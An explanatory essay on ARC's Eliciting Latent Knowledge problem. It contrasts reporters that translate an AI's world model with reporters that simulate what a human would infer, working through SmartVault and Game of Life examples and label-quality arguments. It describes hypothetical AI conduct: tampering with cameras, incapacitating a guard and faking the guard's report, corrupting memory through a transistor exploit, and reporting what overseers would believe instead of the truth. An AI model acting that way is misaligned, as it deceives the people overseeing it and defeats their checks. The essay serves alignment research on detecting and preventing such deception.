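# Translating a human's latent variables versus simulating the human's inference in maps from an AI's world model

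## An AI's world model, a human's world model and the map between them

Translation and simulation are two ways to get answers a human can understand from an AI's world model. A world model is what a system uses to predict its observations. It consists of a representation of what is happening and rules for how that produces observations. An AI's world model may be far more detailed than any person's, and its parts may not correspond to things people have words for. Using it to answer an ordinary question, such as "is the diamond still in its case?", therefore requires a map from the states of the AI's model to the variables a human thinks with.

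One kind of map translates the AI's model, reporting what it implies about the diamond itself. Another kind simulates the human, predicting what they would conclude from the camera footage and giving that as its answer, even when it is mistaken. The two maps agree wherever the human would judge correctly, so right answers in those cases can't show which map a training process has produced. They give different answers when something fools the human, which is also when the human most needs the AI's answer.

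### The SmartVault

The diamond example comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine a building, the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators that combine in complicated ways to stop even very sophisticated burglars. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI operates them.

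The core of that AI is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera will record if the vault carries them out. Humans judge the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. A search then runs through many candidate sequences and picks those whose predicted videos score well under the second model.

A person can follow some of these sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated. Some of the complicated ones may lose the diamond while the video still appears to show it, for example by swapping in a fake or tampering with the camera. Such a sequence scores as well as one that protects the diamond, because the score depends only on the video.

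Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras, including cameras that watch each other, is sensible, but they won't rely on it. It may stop working once the plans get sophisticated enough, and the owner has to keep installing sensors to defend against their own security system. A guard sent to look is just another sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report.

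Their alternative is to use information the vault already contains. Suppose the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen because a robber is going to tamper with the camera. The predictor's internal calculations must then include the tampering, or the forecast would have been wrong. If the human evaluators could access that information, a "no" to "is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be enough for them to reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked. The reporter, a trained add-on that answers questions using the predictor's internal state, is meant to retrieve this information.

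### The vault as a set of variables

The camera's footage is an observation. Whether the diamond is in its case is a latent variable, a quantity in a world model that nobody observes directly, so the owner has to infer it. The owner also has a world model, the human model, which consists of the variables and causal relations the owner uses to explain the same footage.

A Bayes net is a common way to write down such a model. It consists of a diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, and the probabilities of each variable given the variables that point to it. The smallest vault net has two variables, $D$ (the diamond is in the case) and $V$ (the video shows a diamond), with an arrow from $D$ to $V$, so the model is $P(D,V) = P(D)\,P(V \mid D)$.

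It is easy to run a net forwards, first deciding whether the diamond is there and then generating the video. Inference runs backwards, from the video to its best explanation, and can be very hard in a large net. The diamond net is small enough that inference takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner gives the diamond a 90% chance of surviving the night, expects a diamond in the case always to show up on screen, and gives an empty case a 1% chance of looking full. The screen then shows a diamond with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.901$, and an owner who sees one should be $0.9/0.901$, or about 99.9%, sure that it is there.

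A structural causal model replaces the probabilities with an equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and some noise. In the vault example, the video shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if a rare fluke occurs. The equations specify a mechanism, which a Bayes net on its own does not. A net with the arrow drawn from the video to the diamond fits the same probabilities exactly, even though editing the footage would not put a diamond in the case.

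The difference appears under an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Suppose a robber feeds a recorded loop to the owner's screen. The video now shows a diamond whatever is in the case, so it is no evidence that the diamond is there, and someone who knew about the loop would go back to a probability of 90%. In the usual notation, $P(D \mid V)$ is 99.9% and $P(D \mid do(V))$ is 90%. The owner, who takes the loop for ordinary footage, stays at 99.9%. If the robber has also taken the diamond and the predictor's calculations include the theft, the predictor's probability for the diamond is close to zero.

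Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the predictor and the human both reason by inference in Bayes nets, and that the predictor's net is much more detailed. It might include a variable for the voltage on a particular wire. They accept that real neural networks are messier, but they argue that a method for getting honest answers should still work if the predictor is this tidy, and they doubt that messiness would make the problem easier.

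An abstraction map is a function from states of the predictor to states of the human model. In a simple case, the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the human has one variable for where the diamond is, and the map converts the diamond's coordinates into one of the values of the human's variable. When the predictor's variables do not correspond simply to the human's, the problem is called ontology mismatch. For example, an AI might track atoms where people think of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues worry more about mismatches so messy that a human would not recognise the AI's variables as abstractions of anything.

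### Why the map has to end in human variables

People state what they care about in the variables of their own world model. The vault's owner, for example, wants the diamond to be in the case and has no preferences about wire voltages. Wentworth (2020) generalized this in *The Pointers Problem*, arguing that human values are a function of latent variables, and depend on what those variables actually are rather than on anyone's estimate of them. He imagines an AI that learns someone's values by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures, where some of the worlds contain an ongoing genocide. The person ranks a world low when the pictures show mass graves but doesn't notice the other genocides, so the AI concludes that the person prefers mass killings to be hidden.

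He defines the problem as finding which functions of which variables, in the world or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's head, and saying what "correspond" means. Some latent variables may correspond to nothing, as when a person values the happiness of ghosts.

The earliest write-up of the problem that Christiano and colleagues know of is *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which involves no human model. It considers an agent that replaces its world model and finds that its goal no longer refers to anything. For example, an agent that models the world with classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined through the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. One solution is to define goals over sensory input alone, as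 in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, which maximises a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for what the builders want and the agent may seek to manipulate it. The SmartVault's camera footage is also a proxy that an AI could manipulate.

He proposed a map $\phi$ from states of the new model to states of the old one, so that the old utility function $U$ can score the new states as $U \circ \phi$. He wanted $\phi$ to be as close as possible to a perfect structural match between the models. Translating a state from the new model into the old, performing an action there, and translating the result back with a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, should give approximately what the new model predicts directly. In symbols, $\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi \approx T_1^x$, where $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under action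 $x$ in the old and new models. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings.

He tried it on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor is four squares long, then discovers that it has five. The best result from ten runs of a simple search mapped each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one and split the middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. Under this map, the agent still wants to stand at the right end, which is the answer most people would give.

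De Blanc's corridor example has no faked walls, but Christiano and colleagues consider a case where the sensors are rigged, so that the world is in state X and a human takes it for state Y. The map that best satisfies de Blanc's criterion sends X to Y, because this reproduces the dynamics the human expects. A map can therefore meet the criterion perfectly and report a stolen diamond as safe. De Blanc offered his method as an ad hoc way to open the subject, so the case doesn't so much refute him as show how much is left undecided by matching predictions.

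Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a wiki page last edited in 2016, considers the role of the human judge. One person places objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and a second presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry there. A strawberry causes a button press only through her eyes, her judgement and her hand. The trainers want the AI to learn the concept of a strawberry, but they indicate it through her judgement and her button presses. A plastic strawberry that fools her therefore gets a positive label, and a small robot that runs over and presses the button also produces one. Because the AI models her judgement along with the rest of the world, it can learn a concept that refers to her judgement instead of the fruit.

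When ARC announced its report in December 2021, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues regard the pointers problem as essentially the same, and they credit researchers at MIRI, which had a different name when de Blanc wrote his paper there, with having seen it long before. They narrow the problem by asking only for answers that would be unambiguous to someone who understood what had happened, which sets the ghosts aside, and by assuming a predictor trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step to reduce its errors.

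### How ARC tests a proposal

ARC's researchers work by playing a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a situation where it might fail, including how the predictor and the humans reason there. The builder says which reporter the training should produce in that situation, and the breaker answers with a bad reporter it could produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's scenario is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter anyway. If neither argument works, the builder needs a new strategy.

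In the first round of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the builder trains the reporter on situations simple enough for humans to be confident of the answers, and hopes that it stays honest on harder ones. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets. The builder hopes to get a direct translator, which sets each variable in the human's net using the predictor's variables for the same thing. The breaker's counterexample is a human simulator, which infers what a human would believe after seeing the predicted video. The breaker wins because both reporters answer every training question correctly and nothing in the strategy favours the translator.

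In worst-case reasoning, the breaker may use any counterexample, however improbable, so the builder can't object that the breaker's story is unlikely. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later post about the method, explains this rule. But in the breaker's story, the AI must understand the question, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, and there must be good reason to think it has the right answer available, for instance because it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs meets the second condition, but someone who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not, since it is unclear whether that counts as theft. Christiano and colleagues also exclude silly cases, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it answers "banana", arguing that ordinary training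 techniques would deal with those.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano wrote that he wants algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story ending in an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He worries that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. This standard also lets researchers test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. However, a counterexample shows only that a method isn't guaranteed to work, and gives no estimate of how often real training would end in the bad case. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

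ARC's *ELK prize results*, the write-up of a contest for solutions, gives the simplest form of the puzzle. It compares two worlds with the same predicted video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and the diamond is gone. A map that uses only the video must give the same answer for both worlds, while a map that tracks the diamond must give different answers. Yet both map the predictor's net to the human's, get the observations right, and assign a value to every human variable. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which set out the problem for entrants, warns that a search for any mapping between the two nets may therefore turn up the human simulator. We still need a further condition that would show that a map tracks the diamond and not what the human would think of it.

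## How translation and simulation each compute an answer

Both maps start from the predictor's internal state after it has worked out what will happen in the vault, and both produce values for the owner's variables. Christiano and colleagues say that the direct translator fills in what the owner should believe, while the human simulator fills in what the owner would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under oversight of varying quality, still contrasts reporting what a model internally represents with reporting what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

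### What each map carries across

The translator has one function for each of the owner's variables. Each function takes the relevant predictor variables and returns a value for the owner's variable. The function for the diamond's location, for example, turns coordinates into a description the owner would use, such as "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator uses the predicted video only if the owner asks about the video.

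Christiano and colleagues say they can't specify precisely what these functions should do, or even why they should exist. Their working idea is that the predictor's model and the human's model both make good predictions because their variables correspond in some way to reality. The translator should use those correspondences to map the predictor's variables to real things, and those real things to the human's variables. They think research can proceed without a general account, because it is easy to construct cases in which the right translation is obvious.

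The simulator doesn't need these functions. It takes the predicted video out of the predictor's state, together with the earlier footage and the actions, and ignores everything else in there. Then it reasons from that material as the human would. Christiano's earlier post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* writes this as a formula for an idealized human:

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

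Here $q$ is the question, $\omega$ is what the human observes, $s$ is a possible course of events in the human's model, and $O(s)$ is what the human would observe if $s$ happened. The human keeps every course of events that fits the observations and updates the probability of each. The function Answer then turns those probabilities into words. If the question is whether there is a cat in the room, the answer might be "there was until recently, but it probably left just now".

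The translator can end with the same step as the simulator. Let $z$ be the predictor's state, $h$ the human's variables, $f(z)$ the values that the translator gives those variables, $o(z)$ the predicted observations, and $P_H$ probabilities in the human's model. The translator returns $\text{Answer}(q, f(z))$ and the simulator returns $\text{Answer}(q, P_H(h \mid o(z)))$. Both answers are in the human's vocabulary, so a reader can't tell from the wording which map produced them.

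Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the contrast a formal version. In their definition, an agent's honest answer to a question about a variable $Y$ is the value that is most probable under the agent's own causal model $\mathcal{M}^A$, given what the agent observes. So $y$ is honest if, for every other value $\hat{y}$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y\mid \text{observations})\;\ge\;\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat{y}\mid \text{observations}).$$

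They call the alternative an evaluation simulator, because the grader need not be a person. It gives the grader's best guess instead of the agent's. Their definition sets aside ontology mismatch by assuming that the agent and its developers share one set of variables, so an honest agent only has to report a value it already has. In the vault example, the predictor and the owner have different variables, so even an honest answer needs a function that maps the predictor's variables to the owner's.

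### The vault, state by state

A small version of the vault shows exactly where the maps part ways. The predictor has four variables:

- $X$ is where the diamond is: in the case, in a robber's bag, or abroad.
- $C$ is 1 if someone has faked the camera feed, and 0 otherwise.
- $V$ is 1 if the video shows the diamond, which happens if $X$ is the case or $C=1$.
- $G$ is 1 if a guard who opens the case finds the diamond there, which happens only if $X$ is the case.

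The owner's model has $D$, which is 1 if the diamond is in the case, and its own versions of $C$, $V$ and $G$. In the owner's model, $V=1$ if $D=1$ or $C=1$, and $G=D$. The variable $C$ now represents the 1% chance that an empty case looks full, which the earlier calculation treated as a fluke. The owner assigns prior probabilities $P(D=1)=0.9$ and $P(C=1)=0.01$, treats $D$ and $C$ as independent, and sees only $V$. The example leaves out the actions and the earlier footage for simplicity.

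The translator sets $D=1$ if $X$ is "case" and $D=0$ if $X$ is "bag" or "abroad". It copies $C$, $V$ and $G$ unchanged.

The simulator reads $V$ and applies Bayes' rule in the owner's model. If the video shows the diamond, the arithmetic is the same as before and gives $P_H(D=1\mid V=1)=0.9/0.901\approx 0.999$.

A faked camera always shows the diamond, so the probability that the camera is faked is $0.01/0.901$, or about 0.011. That is barely more than the owner's prior of 0.01, which means that a diamond on the screen gives the owner almost no reason to suspect the camera. If the video shows an empty case, the owner can be certain that the diamond has gone and that nobody has faked the feed. The simulator therefore has only two sets of answers to give:

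| Video | $P_H(D=1)$ | $P_H(C=1)$ | $P_H(G=1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the diamond ($V=1$) | 0.999 | 0.011 | 0.999 |
| Shows an empty case ($V=0$) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor has six possible states, because $X$ and $C$ fix the other variables. In the table below, the maps agree if they give the same yes-or-no answer, counting any probability above one half as a yes.

| $X$ | $C$ | $V$ | $G$ | Translator | Simulator | Agree on the diamond? | Agree on the camera? |
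|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| case | 0 | 1 | 1 | $D=1$, $C=0$ | $D=1$: 0.999; $C=1$: 0.011 | yes | yes |
| case | 1 | 1 | 1 | $D=1$, $C=1$ | $D=1$: 0.999; $C=1$: 0.011 | yes | **no** |
| bag | 0 | 0 | 0 | $D=0$, $C=0$ | $D=1$: 0; $C=1$: 0 | yes | yes |
| bag | 1 | 1 | 0 | $D=0$, $C=1$ | $D=1$: 0.999; $C=1$: 0.011 | **no** | **no** |
| abroad | 0 | 0 | 0 | $D=0$, $C=0$ | $D=1$: 0; $C=1$: 0 | yes | yes |
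| abroad | 1 | 1 | 0 | $D=0$, $C=1$ | $D=1$: 0.999; $C=1$: 0.011 | **no** | **no** |

The two maps give the same answers when the camera is working. When the diamond is in the bag and the camera is faked, the translator gives $D=0$, while the simulator gives $D=1$ a probability of 0.999. Their answers about the guard also differ, because the simulator predicts that the guard will find a diamond in the empty case. If the camera is faked but the diamond is safe, the simulator is right about the diamond and wrong about the camera, so someone who only asked about the diamond would not notice the mistake.

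The two maps lose different information. The translator reduces the six states to four combinations of $D$ and $C$, because the owner has no variable that separates a diamond in a bag from a diamond abroad. The simulator reduces them to two, and it groups a diamond in its case with a diamond in a robber's bag, although the owner cares a great deal about the difference.

An abstraction map has to return a single state of the human model, and we can easily get one from the simulator's probabilities by taking the most probable combination of values. When the video shows the diamond, that combination is $D=1$, $C=0$, $V=1$ and $G=1$, with probability $0.9\times 0.99/0.901$, or about 0.989. This gives a coherent picture of the night from the owner's point of view, but if the diamond is in the bag, three of the four values are wrong.

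The simulator's answer also depends on what it assumes the human sees. If the simulated owner sees the guard's finding as well as the video, the only explanation for a diamond on screen and an empty case is a faked camera. The simulator then agrees with the translator about the diamond in all six states. It is still wrong about the camera when the diamond is in the case and the feed is faked, because neither the video nor the guard reveals anything unusual.

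### When the predictor is unsure

So far the predictor has put all its probability on one state. Usually it will spread it over several, and each map then takes a kind of average. The translator gives each answer the total probability of the states it maps to that answer. The simulator works out what the human would conclude from each predicted video and weights each conclusion by the probability the predictor assigns to that video.

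Suppose the predictor gives a 70% chance that the diamond is in the bag and the camera is faked, 20% that the diamond is in the case and the camera works, and 10% that the diamond is abroad and the camera works. Only the second possibility has $D=1$, so the translator gives a 20% chance that the diamond is in the case. The video shows the diamond with probability 0.9, and the simulated owner would then be 99.9% sure that it is in the case, so the simulator returns $0.9\times 0.999$, or about 90%. Under the best-guess rule of Friedl and colleagues, the honest answer is no, but the simulator answers yes.

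The honest answer may still be false. In the example, the diamond has a one in five chance of being in its case, and the predictor itself could be badly mistaken. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen get an offside call wrong and the referee repeats it, the referee's call is honest but untrue. A translator likewise passes on the predictor's information about the diamond, so its answer can be no more accurate than the predictor.

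### Cells and objects in the Game of Life

The vault's predictor has variables with convenient names, but ARC's second worked case, which uses the Game of Life, does not. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps by fixed rules. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The case grew out of *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a write-up of a week's work with Christiano that now carries a notice that ARC's report has made it obsolete.

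The predictor has learned the rules, which are the whole of physics in this universe. Its state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. As observations come in, it throws out every history that doesn't fit them, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and uses those to predict what comes next.

The humans who live there can't see individual cells, only how many are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 region. They explain these counts with objects. One kind has four cells and stays put, another has three and moves back and forth, and a third, the glider, has five and drifts diagonally. People infer that a glider is passing when a difference of five moves through the counts. They sort patterns they find confusing into two catch-all categories, "active" for things that grow and shrink at random and "stable" for things that stay still. On each step, an active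 patch has a 10% chance of turning stable and a 2% chance of throwing off a glider. People use these regularities to build possible histories of objects and discard the ones that don't match the counts. The predictor does the same kind of inference with cells instead of objects.

Each kind of object that the humans recognise is in fact a precise pattern of cells, and the translator has a table of those patterns. To find the probability that a certain spot contains a glider at a certain time, it looks up the glider's pattern, checks each of the predictor's remaining histories for that pattern at that place and time, and adds up the probabilities of the histories where it appears. The table has to store every pattern in full, so the translator grows with the size of the objects.

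The simulator also goes through the predictor's histories, but it takes only the cell counts from each one and runs the human's inference on them. This gives a set of object histories with probabilities. For each object history with a glider at the right spot and time, the simulator multiplies the human's probability for that object history by the predictor's probability for the cell history and adds the product to its total. ARC's pseudocode for the human's inference starts from the predictor's prior, apparently by mistake, since the surrounding text describes the humans as reasoning about objects.

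Translation and simulation give the same answer to many questions. In one of ARC's examples, the question is where a five-cell drifter at (4, 10) on step 30 will be on step 34, and the answer is (5, 11). A translator that follows the cells finds the glider's pattern one place further along the diagonal, and a human who knows how fast drifters move can work out the same position without having heard of cells.

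The translator and the simulator disagree when different arrangements of cells produce the same counts. Suppose the four-cell object is a two-by-two square, which never changes because every live cell in it has three live neighbours. Two such squares, well apart in an otherwise empty region, give a count of eight forever. So does a single ring of eight cells around an empty middle, which the rules also leave unchanged. Suppose the region contains the ring, and a human has to say how many four-cell objects are in it. The human's concepts can describe the ring, because a still object of eight cells would count as "stable". But stable objects come in many sizes, so suppose the human's priors make two squares the more likely explanation for a count of exactly eight. The simulator then answers two, while the translator checks the grid for squares and answers none.

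The Alignment Research Center later returned to this universe and used the search for gliders as a very simple test of another approach, which tries to find structure inside a model by looking at why certain correlations hold.

### A flawless reasoner with the wrong answer

More careful reasoning would not make the simulator honest, because the human looking at the counts made no error in reasoning, and neither did the vault's owner. If a thousand nights follow the owner's priors exactly, the video shows a diamond on 901 of them. On 900 of those the diamond is in its case, and on the other, somebody has faked the camera and the case is empty. An owner who says 99.9% on all 901 nights is calibrated, and thinking harder about the video would not reveal which night was faked. The predictor can identify that night from $X$ and $C$, which the simulator discarded in its first step.

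Friedl and colleagues also assume that the evaluator bases its best guess on the true causal model of the environment, an assumption they call overly optimistic. Even with that model, the evaluator can guess wrong when the truth is latent for it, and an agent that repeats the guess repeats the mistake. A human with a worse model, as in real life, makes other kinds of mistakes too. If the vault's thieves faked the camera on every one of the hundred nights when the case was empty, the screen would show a diamond every night, but the diamond would really be there on only 90% of them. The simulator would still return a 99.9% probability that the diamond is there, because it uses the owner's belief that fakes have nothing to do with thefts.

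The human may also have all the observations but be unable to use them. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams the same data to a person and an AI from its camera and its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The person sees every LiDAR point but can't tell what shapes the points make, so the AI may have far better guesses about the objects nearby. In cases like this, better reasoning can close some of the gap.

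Christiano and colleagues consider the extreme case of that idea, a reporter that does perfect inference in the human's Bayes net. Suppose the SmartVault's camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and an attacker uses number 9. A human observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 checks those, finds nothing and concludes that the camera is fine. The reporter considers all hundred, finds number 9 in the list of actions and reports the tampering. Perfect inference in a large net would take an impossible amount of computing, so they also consider a reporter that does inference as well as it can.

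This reporter is still a human simulator, because it reasons only from the video and the actions, using only the human's variables. They imagine an attack that relies on a fact about transistors to let the vault's AI corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person. The human's net doesn't include that fact, so the perfect reasoner checks every possibility in the net, finds no attack that matches the actions, and reports a working camera. The translator instead sets $C=1$, as long as the predictor has worked out that the memory will fail.

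## Why human-labelled answers do not separate the two maps

Training adjusts a reporter to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its answers differ more from the recorded ones. Suppose the owner of the small vault records on 10,000 nights whether the diamond is in its case. If nobody touches the camera, the translator and the simulator both match every yes-or-no label, so both have a loss of zero.

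Adding nights with a faked camera makes the labels favour the simulator if the owner still writes them. Suppose that on ten of the 10,000 nights a thief fakes the feed and takes the diamond, and the owner records that it is safe. The simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the translator matches only 9,990. As Christiano and colleagues point out, simulating a human is in a sense the correct way to predict the labels, because a human produced them.

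Random mistakes do less harm because neither map can predict them. If the owner ticks the wrong box on ten random nights, both maps lose the same ten points. Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistakes learnable if, for some question, the agent's best guess at what the evaluator will say differs from its best guess at the truth. They prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. Answers earn reward by matching the evaluator's, so where the two guesses differ, the answer the agent expects to earn the most reward is one it thinks is false. The result covers tasks in which the answer earns a reward but doesn't otherwise change the world.

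Their second theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An engineer might accurately label every piece of training code as correct or incorrect, yet miss subtle bugs in code that someone later writes to deceive. An agent that predicts correctness and an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict are both optimal on the training set, so a training strategy that is indifferent between them may produce the second. The theorem does not cover a strategy that has some reason to prefer the first, honest agent. A builder can look for such a reason in the structure of the reporter, as later sections do, or look for labels that the simulator gets wrong.

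### Labels from people who know more

Christiano and colleagues first try taking the labels from a trusted human who operates the vault, tries to fool other humans who are watching, and then answers the questions. The operator knows the feed is fake because the operator faked it. A reporter that simulates the watchers gets those cases wrong, while the translator gets them right.

However, the watchers would understand the trick if the operator explained it, because every step uses ideas already in the human model. The simulator can therefore improve by doing the best inference it can in that model, like the reporter that checks all hundred weaknesses in the camera software.

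Christiano and colleagues argue that even tricks that seem too hard to find this way do not yield training examples that favour the translator. An operator could, for example, encrypt a message that an equally clever watcher might need an impossibly long time to recover, but the predictor faces the same difficulty. If it correctly forecasts a normal-looking video on a night when the operator hacked the camera, it must have identified the weakness, and a reporter that searches as hard can identify it too. If the predictor missed the weakness, the translator will also answer wrongly. Christiano and colleagues admit that the argument has subtleties, which depend on how much computing each reporter needs.

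The better simulator still misses the transistor attack. Christiano and colleagues ask what such a reporter would imagine when a superhuman AI carried one out. It might picture an operator who stumbled on the attack by luck and is as surprised as everyone else. Luck is a poor explanation of a well-aimed attack, so a reporter that looked for a better one might conclude that someone has killed the operator and that a more intelligent AI is choosing the actions. It would not report the tampering under either explanation.

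The next step is to teach the humans about transistors. People extend their models by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", and AI assistants could do much of this faster. The assistants might be untrustworthy, and proposals for avoiding that include debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks hard tasks into pieces small enough for a human to check. Christiano and colleagues assume that all of this works, to see whether a problem remains even then. An operator with the improved model can plan attacks that the old model couldn't describe, and a simulator that uses the old model mislabels them.

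The remaining issue is how much computing is needed. The predictor got its knowledge by gradient descent, while people get theirs by making changes they understand, and there is no particular reason why both should reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computing. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. Training the second could plausibly take far more computing.

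"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls for a method that costs only a little more than training the AI without any safeguards, so that nobody has an incentive to skip it. Within that budget, the assistants can improve the humans' model of the world only up to some best model that they can understand. A reporter that does its best inference in that model answers every training question correctly, as far as the humans and their assistants can tell, but misses any attack that depends on knowledge beyond it.

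A builder could reply that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn, with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues would count this as a win for the builder if someone could argue for it, but they don't see how. When entrants to ARC's contest proposed AI assistants, ARC replied that the human simulator it has in mind already imitates the limit of a process in which an AI helps humans train another AI, which helps them train the next. ARC concedes that such a simulator might be too slow or complicated for training to find, or might even be right about everything, but says that someone would have to show this.

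In the last step, gradient descent learns for the humans. Imitative generalization searches over possible changes to the human's model. For each change, a trained component predicts the forecasts that a human with AI assistants would make after adopting it. The search keeps the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes the human finds improbable. A human then uses the updated model to operate the vault and label the results. If all goes well, the human gains an account of transistors and keeps the old ideas of "diamond" and "robber".

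But the model that predicts best may not have a variable for diamonds. It may discard all the familiar variables, or keep their names and change what they mean, which is worse if the human doesn't notice. The human can then predict the video very well but has no way to tell whether the diamond is in its case.

Christiano and colleagues don't think this is hopeless. They imagine aliens handing us the code that simulates our universe, along with a program that renders it as video. Discovering those rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might need only a few years to work out which parts correspond to people and tables. The right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it. But Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people would recognise it for any model they might receive, and a naive search can return a map that simulates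 the human's inference instead. So trying to get better labels leads back to the original problem of finding a map from an unfamiliar model to the human's variables.

Some contest entrants proposed getting correct labels from computer simulations, in which the programmer knows the diamond's location whatever the camera shows. ARC objects that nobody can build simulations varied and realistic enough to replace real data, and that a reporter might translate honestly inside a simulation but not outside it. Machine learning could produce better simulators, but then someone would have to elicit their latent knowledge.

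Another idea was to hide random parts of the input from the reporter, so that a simulator couldn't tell whether the human had seen a revealing clue. ARC responds that a simulator could guess what the human probably saw, partly from the fact that the human was confident enough for the question to enter the training set.

### A series of better evaluators

Perhaps no evaluator has to be perfect if evaluators keep improving. Suppose $H(1)$, $H(2)$, and so on are increasingly careful judges whose judgements eventually become correct. In the vault, $H(1)$ might watch the video, $H(2)$ might also hear from a guard, and $H(3)$ might have a year to investigate. Training uses labels from $H(1)$ up to $H(N)$, the best judge available, in the hope that the reporter extrapolates from these improving judgements to the correct answers.

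According to ARC, the reporter may instead learn $H(M)$ for some $M$ larger than $N$. This judge is better than any who supplied labels, so the labels give no reason to reject it. If $H(M)$ is simpler and faster to simulate than the translator is to run, nothing in training favours the translator. Even if the series of judges eventually converges on the truth, the reporter may stop at $H(M)$, which a clever enough thief can still fool.

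ARC doubts that tagging each label with the number of the judge who gave it would solve this problem. With tagged labels, the reporter must reproduce both the guard-free mistakes of $H(1)$ and the rarer mistakes of $H(2)$, so a single $H(M)$ no longer fits. The reporter has to learn how answers change with $n$, and we could then ask for the answer at an enormous $n$, such as one million. But the simplest way to fit the labels may be to model the process that produced them, and that process never produces such a large tag. A reporter that models it may treat the tag as a typing error, or answer in some other way unrelated to a perfect judge.

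*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tested tagging on a small scale with language models. In one test, a model checked one-digit sums while the prompt described how suggestible its grader was. When the prompt described a stricter grader than any in training, the model approved 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. Three of the nine runs showed no such gain. The result is encouraging for tagging, but it is easy to imagine a judge who never approves a wrong one-digit sum, and ARC is worried about judges who know things no human knows.

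### How many wrong labels training can bear

The best predictor of what Yudkowsky's button-presser does will always model her, including her mistakes, and better evaluators only postpone this problem. Christiano and colleagues agree that the labels would need to be free of systematic mistakes if nothing else favoured the translator. They still treat label quality as the lesser problem, because training can produce the simulator even from perfect labels, so the training method has to change anyway. If a new method favoured the translator when the labels were perfect, it would also tolerate a few mistakes. They call this tolerance the margin of error.

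Suppose a map loses one point for each label it misses, and some feature of training gives the translator a $k$-point advantage. The translator scores higher than the simulator as long as the labels contain fewer than $k$ learnable mistakes. If $k$ is barely above zero, a single mistake can be enough to put the simulator ahead.

Christiano and colleagues use the example of a billion labels without one error, which suggests an error rate of about $10^{-9}$. If errors are independent, that rate gives only about a 37% chance that all the labels are correct. A rate ten times lower raises the chance to 90%. They think such rates are achievable with care, and offer several ways to reduce the care needed.

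The simplest fix is a more forgiving loss. The training process generates an alternative to the reporter's answer, and the reporter loses a point only if a human judges its answer unambiguously worse. It is then not penalised for wording an answer differently from a human or for disagreeing on a borderline case, penalties that a simulator could otherwise exploit.

Probabilities are hard to judge, because on a night when the diamond stays put, a forecast of 10% is not clearly worse than one of 90%. One remedy is to have the predictor sample many specific courses of events and the reporter answer about each, so that the share of "yes" answers gives the probability. But the forgiving loss does not help when the human is confidently wrong. An owner looking at a flawless fake will judge "the diamond is gone" unambiguously worse than "the diamond is there".

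For those cases, Christiano and colleagues would train an AI critic to point out how the human might be wrong. The human can then decline to judge, which is fine if enough confident cases are left to train on. They expect finding these possible errors to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the events and the human's judgement of them. They note that a sophisticated AI might be able to make a human doubt anything, and they rely on methods such as debate to prevent this.

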